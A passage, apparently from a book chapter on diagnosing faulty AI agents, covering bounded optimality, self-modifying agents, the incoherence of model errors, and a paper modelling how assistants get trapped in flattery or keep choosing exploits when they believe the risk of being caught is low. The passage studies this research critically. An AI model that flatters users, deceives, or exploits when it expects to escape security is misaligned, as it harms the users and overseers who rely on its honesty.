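The definition ranks whole programs rather than individual decisions. An earlier proposal by the statistician I. J. Good, known as type II or metalevel rationality, required an agent to find the best combination of computation and action for each decision. But working out which computations are worth doing is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by leaving the optimisation to the designer, who can do it before the agent starts work.

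Tournament chess illustrates the difference between perfect rationality and bounded optimality. A perfectly rational player would always make the move that maximised its expected points. A program could in principle search every line of play to the end, but it would lose on time long before it moved. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, most of which do not play chess at all. At least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules, and that program is bounded-optimal even if it often plays a bad move, though nobody knows which program it is.

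To find provably optimal programs, Russell and Subramanian studied a much simpler kind of machine, such as a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. The machine runs a fixed sequence of rules and, when time runs out, acts on the best answer it has finished, so the best program depends on the deadline. In one of their examples, the first rule takes 2 seconds and gives answers of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7.

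| Deadline | Best program | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| After exactly 4 seconds | First rule | 0.2 |
| After exactly 6 seconds | Second rule | 0.5 |
| After exactly 8 seconds | Third rule | 0.7 |
| At any moment in the first 10 seconds, all equally likely | Second rule, alone or after the first | 0.25 |

A machine with a four-second deadline should therefore use the rule that would otherwise be the worst. An examiner would need to know about the deadline before objecting to that choice.

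If there is no deadline but each second of computation reduces the result's value by the same amount c, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is the single rule with the highest value of quality − c × time. The same calculation favoured the box model over the full model at v = 10. The theorem covers only programs that run a fixed sequence of rules, so it does not apply to the combined design, which runs the full model on some parcels and skips it on others. The box model is therefore the best program for a machine that can only run fixed sequences, but not for one that can also branch on a condition. An examiner has to check which programs a shortcut was compared with before calling it optimal.

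### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists apply the same idea to people. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the reasoning and decision strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources, and says its mathematical theory is based on bounded optimality. For example, a shopper who rounds every price to the nearest pound treats an item that costs £3.80 as if it cost £4. Her total for twenty items will usually be within a pound or two of the true total, which is close enough to tell her that £60 will cover a bill of about £50. Adding up the pence would take longer and wouldn't change what she does.

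Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that models of this kind can reconcile the mind's most impressive skills with people's apparent irrationality. They also point out that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation of behaviour. The method is meant to help researchers narrow these down by assuming that a mechanism must respect the mind's limits and make good use of its resources.

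Russell and Subramanian start with a machine and look for the best program for it, while a psychologist starts with behaviour and looks for the limits under which it would be the best available. The psychologist's inference is riskier, because a researcher who can choose the limits freely can find some that fit almost any behaviour. Someone examining an artificial agent is in a better position because she can read the computer's memory and speed from its specifications, whereas the psychologist has to estimate those of the brain.

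### When the wrong model predicts better

In the parcel example, the false assumption saves computation but reduces accuracy. Wainwright (2006), in *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields*, found a case in which a false model improves accuracy when exact calculation would take more computation than the agent has available.

A Markov random field is a network of uncertain quantities, each of which depends directly only on its neighbours. The pixels of a photograph are an example, since a dark pixel usually has dark pixels next to it. An agent that uses such a network first estimates from past data how strongly neighbours influence each other, and then uses those estimates to make predictions, for instance to remove the noise from a new photograph. Both steps involve probabilities that generally take too much computation to calculate exactly, because there are too many combinations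 to add up.

Suppose that the agent therefore uses an approximation in the second stage. Wainwright showed that using the same approximation in the first stage can be better than making the estimates as accurate as possible, because the two errors partly cancel. This is true even though the resulting estimates would still be wrong with infinite data.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the true strength of the link between two pixels is 0.6 and that they match 80% of the time. Given the true strength, the approximation overstates the link's effect and predicts a match 90% of the time. If the agent fits the strength using the same approximation, it settles on 0.4, the value at which the approximation predicts the observed 80%. The agent now predicts correctly from a false belief about the link's strength. An engineer who corrected the strength to 0.6 would make the prediction worse.

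The cancellation is exact when the new photograph is pure noise, because the agent's prediction then depends only on the model. When the photograph is nearly perfect, the agent can more or less copy it, so the model hardly matters. For the cases in between, Wainwright proved an upper limit on how much worse the method can be than the best possible prediction. The proof requires a stable approximation, meaning one whose output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly.

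Wainwright tested the method on grids of 64 quantities and compared it with two alternatives. One ignored the links, and the other used belief propagation, a popular approximation that is not always stable. With weak links, all three did well. As the links became stronger, belief propagation's error rose to as much as 50% above the best possible, sometimes worse than ignoring the links, while his method remained stable. Neither alternative used his approximation with the true link strengths, so the argument for preferring the wrong estimates rests more on his theory than on these tests.

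The agent's false belief is useful for little besides prediction by that approximation. Exact prediction with the true strengths is still the best possible, and an agent that got a faster computer and switched to exact prediction would have to replace its estimates. The estimates would also mislead a scientist who wanted to know how strongly neighbouring pixels influence each other.

### Planning models that preserve only values

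Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this dependence on use into a principle for building models. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Some agents plan with a model that predicts the reward and the next state after each action. They estimate the value of a state, meaning the total reward they can expect from there on, by repeating a calculation called a Bellman update:

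new value of a state = average of (reward + γ × value of the next state).

The average is over the actions the agent's policy might choose and the next states the model predicts. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets, even if they differ in every other respect.

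A robot takes an unreliable lift that stops at the first floor half the time and at the third floor the other half. The first floor has a value of 4 to the robot and the third has a value of 8, so the average is 6. The robot's model predicts that the lift always stops at the second floor, which also has a value of 6. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the model and the lift's true probabilities both give an update of 5.4. The model's prediction is therefore wrong on every trip but never makes the robot's plans worse.

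Then the charging point on the third floor breaks, and the value of that floor drops from 8 to 2. The correct update is now 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, but the robot's model still gives 5.4 because the value of the second floor has not changed. The robot will take the lift when it should not. Its model of the lift is no worse than before, but with the new values it no longer gives the same update as the true model.

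Grimm and colleagues show that the set of such false models shrinks as an agent has to handle more policies and value functions. In a world with ten states and two actions, a model needs 180 independent numbers to describe how states follow one another. If the model only has to be right for two independent policies and five independent value functions, up to 100 of those numbers can remain free. With ten independent value functions, none can, so only the true model is left. An agent can therefore hold many false beliefs without harming its performance if its task is narrow, but none if it has to be ready for any task.

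They also prove that an agent with a limited model can plan worse if it aims for accurate predictions. The usual method chooses the model that makes the observed data most likely. This spreads the model's limited capacity over everything the agent might want to predict, so the method can miss a model of the same size that would have been perfect for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a later paper on the same principle, also notes that classical methods may model irrelevant aspects of the environment.

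In experiments, Grimm and colleagues collected data by acting at random in small simulated worlds, fitted both types of model, and used each to plan. In a maze of four rooms and a game of catching a falling object, the value-equivalent models did better in every comparison, and the advantage was greatest when the models had to be very small. They did better at balancing a pole on a moving cart as well. These are simple problems. For larger ones, the paper points to earlier successes such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, but it presents the claim that value equivalence explains them as a conjecture. (Three of the paper's four authors worked at DeepMind.)

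The Othello networks in the previous section, which recovered enough of the board to find the legal moves, seem to have saved computation in a similar way, although nobody designed them to. In both cases, it is more useful to ask which decisions depend on the model, and whether those decisions are about to change, than to ask whether the model is accurate.

### Taking things for granted

Philosophers have reached a similar view of ordinary belief. If an agent can have degrees of confidence, it is not obvious why it should also believe anything outright. According to Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, an increasingly popular answer is that outright beliefs simplify reasoning by letting a thinker ignore small probabilities of error.

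Taking likely facts for granted can save a lot of computation. Suppose the success of a delivery depends on ten independent facts, such as whether the van will start and whether the bridge is open, and each is 99% likely to be favourable. An agent that considers every combination has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases to plan for. If it takes nine of the facts for granted, it has only two. But at least one of those nine will be unfavourable 8.6% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹). Each of the nine beliefs is probably true, so the agent's error is mainly to treat them as certain.

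What a thinker takes for granted can change with the context. The same agent might reconsider whether the bridge is open if it had to deliver a donated heart. Some philosophers hold that thinkers handle such changes by what Staffel calls pseudo-conditionalization. Roughly, someone who starts to take it for granted that the bridge is open adjusts her other degrees of confidence as if she had just learned that it was. Staffel objects that this resembles Bayesian updating, which is notoriously complicated, so it is hard to see how beliefs that work this way simplify anything. Kinney, in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, agrees that Staffel's model of the process is as intractable as exact Bayesian updating, and proposes a different account of how beliefs simplify reasoning.

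An engineer can check whether a false belief saves an artificial agent computation by counting the agent's operations. A planner saves computation if it fixes nine facts before it starts and never constructs the other cases. If it builds the full table of 1,024 cases and then deletes those in which the bridge is closed, it saves no computation, so its maker cannot defend its false certainty as a trade-off.

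Shortcuts can also make an agent's beliefs inconsistent. Suppose a weather program uses one quick method to estimate the chance of rain and another to estimate the chance of a storm, defined as rain with strong wind. It puts rain at 35% and a storm at 36%. These can't both be right, since every storm includes rain. The true chances are 40% and 34%. A second program uses one small model for both estimates, which keeps them consistent, but it puts rain at 60% and a storm at 20%. The first program is incoherent but much more accurate, so it would be more useful to most people planning a picnic.

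The first program's incoherent estimates would lose it money if it traded on them. It would pay 36 cents for a ticket worth a dollar in a storm and sell a ticket worth a dollar in any rain for 35 cents, losing at least a cent whatever the weather. Setting both estimates to 35.5% makes them coherent and brings both closer to the truth. This is easy with two estimates, but with hundreds of overlapping events, finding a coherent set close to the original can require the computation that the quick methods were meant to avoid. An examiner who finds an inconsistency should therefore ask how much computation the repair would have needed and whether anyone could have exploited the error.

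Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled* summarises a more demanding view from Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, that thinkers who cannot be ideally rational should still try to approximate the Bayesian ideal, because the more rational they are, the more of its benefits they enjoy. Wainwright's result shows that applying this advice to one component at a time is risky. Correcting the estimates but keeping the approximation brings one part of the agent closer to the ideal but can make the agent's predictions worse, so the advice is safer when applied to the agent as a whole.

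### Agents that rewrite themselves

The errors discussed so far each do a fixed amount of harm. In an agent that can change its own program, a small error might grow, because the agent would use its faulty reasoning to choose how it reasons in future. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined which kinds of error can grow in this way in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*.

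They started from an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and others that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself. They then relaxed the assumption of perfect rationality in several ways, two of which matter here. An agent with an inaccurate belief always chooses the best action according to its model, but its predicted probabilities are wrong by up to ε. An imperfect optimiser has an accurate model but may choose an action whose expected value is up to ε below the best. In both cases the agent receives between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step and discounts later utility by a factor of γ per step, so the most it can expect from any point on is 1/(1 − γ).

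For the imperfect optimiser, the worst possible loss from step t onwards is

ε / γ^(t − 1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

The reason is that a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t − 1) × δ when the agent looks ahead from step 1. The agent may therefore accept a modification that will be disastrous later, because the disaster is so far off that it falls within the permitted error of ε. For the agent with an inaccurate belief, the corresponding limit is

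2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which doesn't contain t at all. Such an agent never wants to become a version of itself that does worse by its own lights. It goes on acting well according to a slightly wrong model, and the damage stays the same size.

The table shows both limits for γ = 0.9, where an agent can lose at most 10. The optimiser's error is 0.1 units of utility, and the belief's error is one percentage point.

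| Step | Imperfect optimiser: worst loss from here on | Inaccurate belief: worst loss from here on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 21 | 0.82 | 1.65 |
| 31 | 2.36 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 10 (everything) | 1.65 |

This result bears on the choice between two ways of saving computation. A route planner can work from a false belief, a simplified map, and find the exact shortest path on it. Or it can keep its beliefs true by using an accurate map, but optimise imperfectly, stopping the search early with a route that is probably good. If the planner could also rewrite itself, the theorems would give some reason to prefer the simplified map, though Tětek and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

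It would be a weak reason, however, because a loss that does not grow can still be enormous. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, an error of one percentage point in the agent's beliefs puts the limit on the loss at 99.5 out of a possible 100, and the true worst case is at least half of that. The theorem also assumes that the belief's error never exceeds ε in any situation, whereas a simplified model's errors usually get larger when the agent enters unfamiliar territory. It also assumes perfect optimisation. If an agent has false beliefs and also optimises imperfectly, as most real agents would, the possible loss can grow exponentially again.

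The growing loss is a worst case, and the paper states that not every such agent would perform so badly. Someone who cared less about later steps, at the agent's discount rate, would have no reason to worry, because the whole future loss, valued from step 1, is at most ε. The loss is a problem when a designer cares about the distant future and added the discount only to make the computation manageable. The model also leaves out people who could notice the deterioration and correct it.

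### Whether some limit excuses every error

If limited computation can justify a false belief, someone might justify any false belief by finding a suitable limit. For example, an agent could answer "yes, it fits" for every parcel without looking. If 80% of parcels do fit, this agent is right 80% of the time and uses no computation. It beats the box model whenever a right answer is worth less than about 0.13, so a defender only has to claim that right answers are worth 0.1 to rank it best of the four. The defender could also claim that the computer had no room for any other program, or that the company had expected only small parcels.

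Bounded optimality rules out these moves because the machine, the environments and the utility function are all fixed before anyone compares programs. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as external to the agent and as defining the problem the designer has to solve. The designer therefore sets the value of a right answer. If an agent gives too much weight to saving computation, being optimal by its own weighting does not make it boundedly optimal. Evidence for the designer's figures, like evidence for the designer's intentions generally, has to come from documents that existed before the failure.

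Each of the three claims can also be tested. An examiner can measure the computer's memory and run a better program on it. She can compare the parcels the company expected with those it received. If the box model's accuracy on the real parcels is below 94.2%, for instance, the full model is the better choice even at v = 10. A claim about the value of right answers is harder to test, but the company's other decisions provide evidence. If the company pays a driver 15 units to bring back each misjudged parcel, it cannot easily claim that a right answer is worth 0.1.

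Applying the definition more strictly causes the opposite problem. Almost every agent would fail, because hardly any real program is the best one its computer could run. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the strict notion may be too strong and offer a looser one, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its worst-case form, a program meets this standard if, on a machine k times faster or larger, its worst results in sufficiently complex environments would be at least as good as those of any other program on the original machine. The looser standard is useful for proving theorems, but it gives the defender an excuse again, because they can always ask for a larger k. Russell and Subramanian say that they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous".

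An examiner can avoid both problems by comparing the agent with a particular alternative, much as American courts do when they ask for a reasonable alternative design. If the company's computer could run the box model with a check, that alternative is enough to show that the box model alone was not optimal, and she doesn't have to find the best program for sorting parcels.

The company may reply that somebody would have had to design the check. That work counts, since engineers have limited time too. Suppose it would have taken 10,000 units. At a gain of 0.33 units per parcel, the check would make up for the design work after about 30,000 parcels. A village post office might never handle that many, so its box model could be a reasonable way to save effort. A company that handles a million parcels a year would reach that number in eleven days.

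## Whether the error is random or consistent

Two parcel-sorting programs can each misjudge 5% of parcels in different ways. The box model misjudges the same bulging parcels every time it sees them. An erratic program might misjudge any parcel one time in twenty, so a second attempt would correct most of its mistakes but none of the box model's. An examiner can therefore learn something about the cause of an error by running the agent again.

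### Bias, variance and incoherence

Suppose an agent answers the same numerical question many times. Three quantities describe its answers:

- The bias is the average answer minus the correct answer.
- The variance is the average squared distance between each answer and the average answer.
- The mean squared error is the average squared distance between each answer and the correct answer.

If there is exactly one correct answer, the mean squared error equals bias² + variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to define a measure of how erratic an agent's mistakes are:

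incoherence = variance / error.

The table applies it to three agents when the correct answer is 0.

| Agent's answers | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 and −3 equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 and 0 equally often | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Incoherence describes the kind of error an agent makes, not the amount. The agent that always answers 3 is exactly as inaccurate as the one that alternates between 3 and −3. The agent in the last row is more accurate than the one that always answers 3, but more incoherent, because it is sometimes right.

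Averaging reduces variance but not bias. If we average nine independent answers from the agent that gives 3 and −3, the variance drops from 9 to 1, but averaging nine answers from the agent that always gives 3 still gives 3. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with OpenAI's model o4-mini, which answered each question in a science test 320 times. When they averaged its answers in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group and the bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually cannot undo one attempt before making the next.

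Statisticians traditionally measure variance by training a model several times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues mostly kept the model fixed and varied the random choices it makes when generating text. In some tests they also varied the sample questions that came before the real one. An incoherence figure depends on what the tester varied. If a program makes no random choices and receives the same input each time, any mistake it makes has an incoherence of 0, whatever caused it.

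### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

The main models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They were among the leading reasoning models when the researchers did the work in summer 2025, but their developers have since released much stronger ones. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), fixed bugs in real software for the SWE-bench benchmark, and answered questions such as whether they would accept being switched off. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

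Incoherence is easiest to calculate on SWE-bench because a repair either passes or fails each automatic test. If a model's repairs fail a test in a share e of the runs, the error is e, the bias² is e² and the variance is e × (1 − e), so the incoherence is 1 − e. Failing the test in 6 of 30 runs gives an error of 0.2 and an incoherence of 0.8, while failing it in all 30 gives an error of 1 and an incoherence of 0.

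Hägele and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long the models reasoned, or by how many actions they took, and found that incoherence rose with length for every model. Some critics called this trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but a model could make the same mistake every time on a hard task. Under the formula for SWE-bench, a model's incoherence falls when it fails a given test more often.

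The researchers also compared different attempts at the same task. For each GPQA question, they split a model's runs by whether it reasoned for longer or shorter than its median. The longer runs were much more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar. Runs with more actions on SWE-bench showed the same pattern. Task difficulty cannot explain the difference, because both groups contain the same tasks.

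Long reasoning may accompany erratic mistakes without causing them. When the researchers used the developers' own settings to give the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A long run may therefore be a sign that the model is already having trouble with the task.

The evidence from the safety questions is weaker. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run, but the researchers chose that question because its variance was among the highest in the set. They also showed only the groups of multiple-choice safety questions where they saw a noticeable trend.

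### Mixed results on size

Larger models made fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes were not reliably more or less consistent than those of smaller models. On easy MMLU questions, the larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the paper calls this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 also became somewhat more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, while Meta's Llama 3 did not. Critics noted that Gemma 3 became less incoherent with size on the other four groups of questions, and accused the paper of emphasising the exceptions.

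Two other results suggest that incoherence increases with size or intelligence. One is an earlier survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper. Five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, famous humans, institutions and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent. The survey recorded the opinions of these eleven people and did not test the entities over repeated runs.

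The other result comes from a synthetic experiment with an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest value of a function. The researchers used one to generate 20,000 paths down a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions, and trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the optimiser's next step. They then let each transformer take 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

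That interpretation needs care because these transformers made no random choices, so all their variance came from the different starting points. Suppose a robot that has to stop at a line always stops three metres short, because it overestimates how far it will roll after cutting its motor. If the line is at 0, the robot stops at −3 when it starts from the left and at 3 when it starts from the right. Its incoherence over the two starting points is 1, although one false belief explains both errors. An examiner who started it repeatedly from the left would find an incoherence of 0.

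Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Three objections to the measure

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence". In everyday language, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or undermines its own plans. The technical measure has little to do with this. A model with a bias² of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 has an incoherence of 0.999, yet it is almost never far from the right answer. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0, which counts as perfectly coherent. Choosing at random can also be the best strategy, as it is in rock, paper, scissors against a skilled opponent, but it would look incoherent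 on a test that compared each choice with a fixed "correct" one.

The researchers accepted part of this criticism. They now call the measure "error-incoherence", say that it is separate from the overall error rate, and concede that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. They also agreed about the broken program. But they argued that the measure is relevant to safety because, if a powerful model's rare failures are mostly variance, its copies are less likely to pursue the same wrong goal at the same time. That is a reasonable point about coordination between copies, though a single erratic failure can still do great harm.

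Another critic accepted the finding but argued that it lumps together three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of something it read thousands of words earlier. It may never look for information that it could have obtained with one question. Or it may have all the relevant information and still choose badly because it weighs its values wrongly. The critic proposed a test for each:

1. Repeat the forgotten information just before the decision. If the agent now chooses well, it had lost track.
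2. Offer the agent an easy way to ask for more information. If it asks and then chooses well, it had failed to look.
3. Treat the failures that survive both changes as likely faults in its values.

The critic expected lost information to explain most of the rise in incoherence with length, but had not run the tests. Even if that guess is wrong, the tests would be useful to an examiner because each points to a different repair. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism behind the trend, so their paper leaves the question open.

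The objection about bias matters most for telling a bug from a rejected value. A small transformer that stops far from the bottom of the bowl has a large bias because it lacks the ability to get there, and nobody would conclude that it has a different goal. An archer whose arrows always land left of the target may be unable to correct for the wind, or may be aiming at a different target. Critics argued that the paper treats bias as a sign of misaligned goals, and that a fall in bias among small, incompetent models is therefore no evidence about the goals of competent ones.

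One of the researchers replied that a lack of ability can itself produce a consistent tendency, and that trends measured in small systems often predict the behaviour of large ones better than thought experiments do. The reply defends the measurement but doesn't answer the objection, since an examiner who finds the tendency still doesn't know its cause. The paper divides bias differently, into the distance between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the distance between that objective and what the developer intended. Hägele and colleagues believed the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they expect it to dominate in capable models whose developers choose a poor objective, such as a scoring scheme that rewards guessing.

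### How a wrong model can sustain itself

Consistent error can also come from a world-model that the agent's own experience never corrects. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that this explains why language models persist in flattery, invention and deception. They take their mathematics from economics. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo studied players who may be unable to represent the game they are really playing. Such a player has a misspecified model, meaning that every version of the world it can consider is false. It learns as follows:

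1. It acts and observes the results.
2. Among the versions of the world it can represent, it adopts the one that fits those results best.
3. It takes the action that this version predicts will do best, and returns to step 1.

An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if its results lead the agent to adopt a model of the world in which that action is best. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if players' behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium.

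Behaviour does not always settle down, so they later introduced the broader idea of Berk-Nash rationalizability. A set of actions is self-justifying if every action in it is best under some version of the world that fits the results of actions in the set. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to at least one such set. To find all the rationalizable actions, one starts with everything the agent could do, keeps only the actions that are best under some version that fits the results of actions in the current set, and repeats until the set stops shrinking. Under the theory's assumptions about learning, any action the agent keeps returning to in the long run is rationalizable.

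Xu and colleagues apply this to an assistant whose users hold mistaken opinions. The assistant can agree with a user or correct them. Let s be the chance that users reward agreement and h the chance that they reward a correction. These are separate numbers, but the assistant assumes that they always add up to 1, so it stores only one number, θ, for agreement and takes 1 − θ for correction. If it agrees in a share a of its conversations, the value that fits its experience best is

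θ = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − h).

It agrees when θ is above 0.5 and corrects when θ is below 0.5.

Suppose s = 0.6 and h = 0.8, so correcting users is the better policy. An assistant that always agrees finds that users reward it 60% of the time. It infers that they would reward corrections only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. It never discovers that the true figure is 80% because it never corrects anyone. An assistant that starts out correcting users infers that agreement would succeed only 20% of the time, so it keeps correcting them. Both assistants are in equilibrium, and their starting points determine which policy they follow.

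Suppose s = 0.3 and h = 0.4. An assistant that always agrees earns a reward 30% of the time, infers that corrections would earn one 70% of the time, and switches to always correcting. It then earns a reward 40% of the time, infers that agreement would earn one 60% of the time, and switches back.

| s | h | Assistant with the false assumption | Assistant that knows s and h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Agrees | Agrees |
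| 0.3 | 0.8 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Settles on either, depending on its history | Corrects |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Switches back and forth | Corrects |

The last two rows complicate the test by repeated runs, because they show that behaviour can be erratic even when the error in the world-model is fixed. With s = 0.6 and h = 0.8, twenty assistants with different histories might divide into ten that always agree and ten that always offer corrections. With s = 0.3 and h = 0.4, a single assistant keeps changing its behaviour. An examiner would measure a lot of variance in both cases, although the false assumption is the same.

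For strategic deception, the paper uses a game in which an honest report earns 10 points, a successful exploit earns 100 and getting caught loses 100. Exploiting has the higher average score if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Suppose an agent cannot represent any chance above 10%. Even if security catches it every time, its best-fitting estimate is 10%, which gives an exploit an average score of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points, so it keeps exploiting however often it fails. An agent that can only represent chances above 90% will never try an exploit, even if nobody is watching.

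### Two games with six language models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, which they treat as six model families. They did not train the models. Each model played 50 rounds at a time, with the results of the last ten rounds in its prompt. The researchers treated this as how the model updated its beliefs.

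In the first game, users made false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model could agree or correct them. The researchers prompted it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check its history for what had earned a reward. They tried 100 combinations of s and h, with ten repetitions of each. The results followed the pattern in the table. The models almost always corrected the user when only corrections usually earned a reward, and almost always agreed when only agreement did. When both usually earned a reward, the results varied widely between repetitions, and when neither did, the models switched most often.

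However, a much simpler agent that repeats its last action after a reward and changes it after a failure would produce a similar pattern. It has no model of its users and makes no assumption about s and h. With s = 0.3 and h = 0.4 it would switch in about 65% of rounds, and with s = 0.6 and h = 0.8 in about 27%. A learner with a correct model could also get stuck on agreement if it had seen only ten results and never tried the alternative. Xu and colleagues claim to have ruled out standard equilibrium models, but they compare their results with an agent that already knows both chances. The experiment gives some evidence against that agent, but very little for the theory's particular false assumption.

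It would be better to test for the assumption directly. The researchers could show a model a history in which it agreed and corrected equally often, with agreement rewarded 60% of the time and correction 80%, and ask it to predict both rates. A model that assumes the rates add up to 100% would predict about 40% and 60%, however long the history was, while one that had only lacked experience would get both roughly right.

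The second game has a more serious problem, because the researchers set the agents' beliefs in the prompt. To create an agent that could not believe in a high risk, they told it that it was "structurally OPTIMISTIC", that it put the risk below 10%, and that it rarely changed this belief, even after failures. It then chose the exploit almost every time, even when security always caught it. To create a cautious agent, they told it that the risk was above 90%, and it almost never chose the exploit. These results show that the models followed instructions about what to believe, but not that a language model left to form its own beliefs would become trapped in the same way. The researchers also told the cautious agent that safety was its highest priority, so its restraint may have come from that instruction instead of the belief about risk.

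A third prompt told the model to estimate the risk from its history but to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. These agents chose the exploit less often as the risk rose, though many still sometimes chose it when the risk was above the 45% threshold. The theory allows either action for such an agent, so hardly any result could have counted against the theory.

The theorems do not depend on the experiments. If an agent has a model like the one in the theory, it can persist in a bad policy while learning correctly from everything it observes. It is still an open question whether any real chatbot flatters its users for this reason.

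### Repeated runs and the three verdicts

A bug, a trade-off and a rejected value can each produce either random or consistent errors, so an examiner cannot identify the cause from the pattern alone.

| Verdict | Steady error | Erratic error |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | A factorial program adds instead of multiplying and returns 16 every time | A loose cable corrupts some of a robot's distance readings |
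| Trade-off | The box model misjudges the same bulging parcels | A program saves time by estimating a parcel's volume from a few random points |
| Rejected value | An assistant always flatters users, against its designer's wishes | An assistant values flattery almost as much as honesty and flatters in about half its runs |

Whether an error looks random or consistent also depends on what the examiner counts as the error. DeepSeek-V3 invented a different birthday for Adam Kalai each time, but it always guessed, against its instructions. The examiner would find variance in the dates but bias in the decision to guess, and the bias is more useful to know about when repairing the model.

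Repeated runs are better at narrowing down causes. If an agent's answers to the same input scatter evenly around the truth, a fixed false belief about that quantity is unlikely to be the cause, and the examiner can look for noise in the sensors, the hardware or the program's random choices. If the answers are consistently wrong in the same way, she can change one thing at a time, such as the wording, the starting point or the agent's history, until the error changes. The robot that stops three metres short would reveal its mistake if she started it from the other side. Forcing the flattering assistant to correct some users would show whether it had simply lacked experience of doing so.

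She also needs enough runs. Thirty, the number Hägele and colleagues used, are enough to describe common mistakes, but an agent that fails once in a hundred attempts has a 74% chance of getting through 30 without a failure. Describing a rare and dangerous mistake may take thousands of runs.

Variance is a malfunction by itself only when the chosen standard requires consistency. A company may want its story-writing program to produce something different every time. But if a bank promises to treat identical loan applications identically, an agent that approves the same application in 15 of 30 runs fails to meet that standard, even if the applicant is borderline and either decision would be reasonable.

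## Whether the cause is a belief or a value

Repeated runs may show that an agent skips a safety check every time, but they don't show whether the agent underestimates the danger or gives it little weight. The repair depends on which it is, because better information would correct only an underestimate.

### Three agents that skip the same check

Suppose a factory robot can test its brakes before it moves a heavy load. The test costs 2 units, counting time and electricity. Without it, there is a 10% chance of an accident that does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm of skipping the test is 0.1 × 100 = 10. By the designer's figures, the robot should run the test every time. The designer tries out three agents as the robot's controller, and all of them skip it:

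- Agent A believes that the chance of an accident is 1%. It calculates an expected harm of 1, which is less than the cost of the test.
- Agent B knows that the chance is 10%, but it counts an accident as 10 units of harm instead of 100. It also arrives at an expected harm of 1.
- Agent C has the chance and the harm right, but it counts the cost of the test six times over, as 12.

Agent A has a false belief, while B and C have accurate beliefs but weightings that differ from the designer's. The designer can learn more by changing the situation. Each entry in the table compares the expected harm with the burden of the test, as the agent weighs them.

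| Situation | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 against 2: skips | 1 against 2: skips | 10 against 12: skips |
| Convincing evidence that the chance is 10% | 10 against 2: tests | 1 against 2: skips | 10 against 12: skips |
| Cost of the test falls to 1.5 | 1 against 1.5: skips | 1 against 1.5: skips | 10 against 9: tests |

Evidence about the chance of an accident changes only A's behaviour, the lower cost changes only C's, and B responds to neither.

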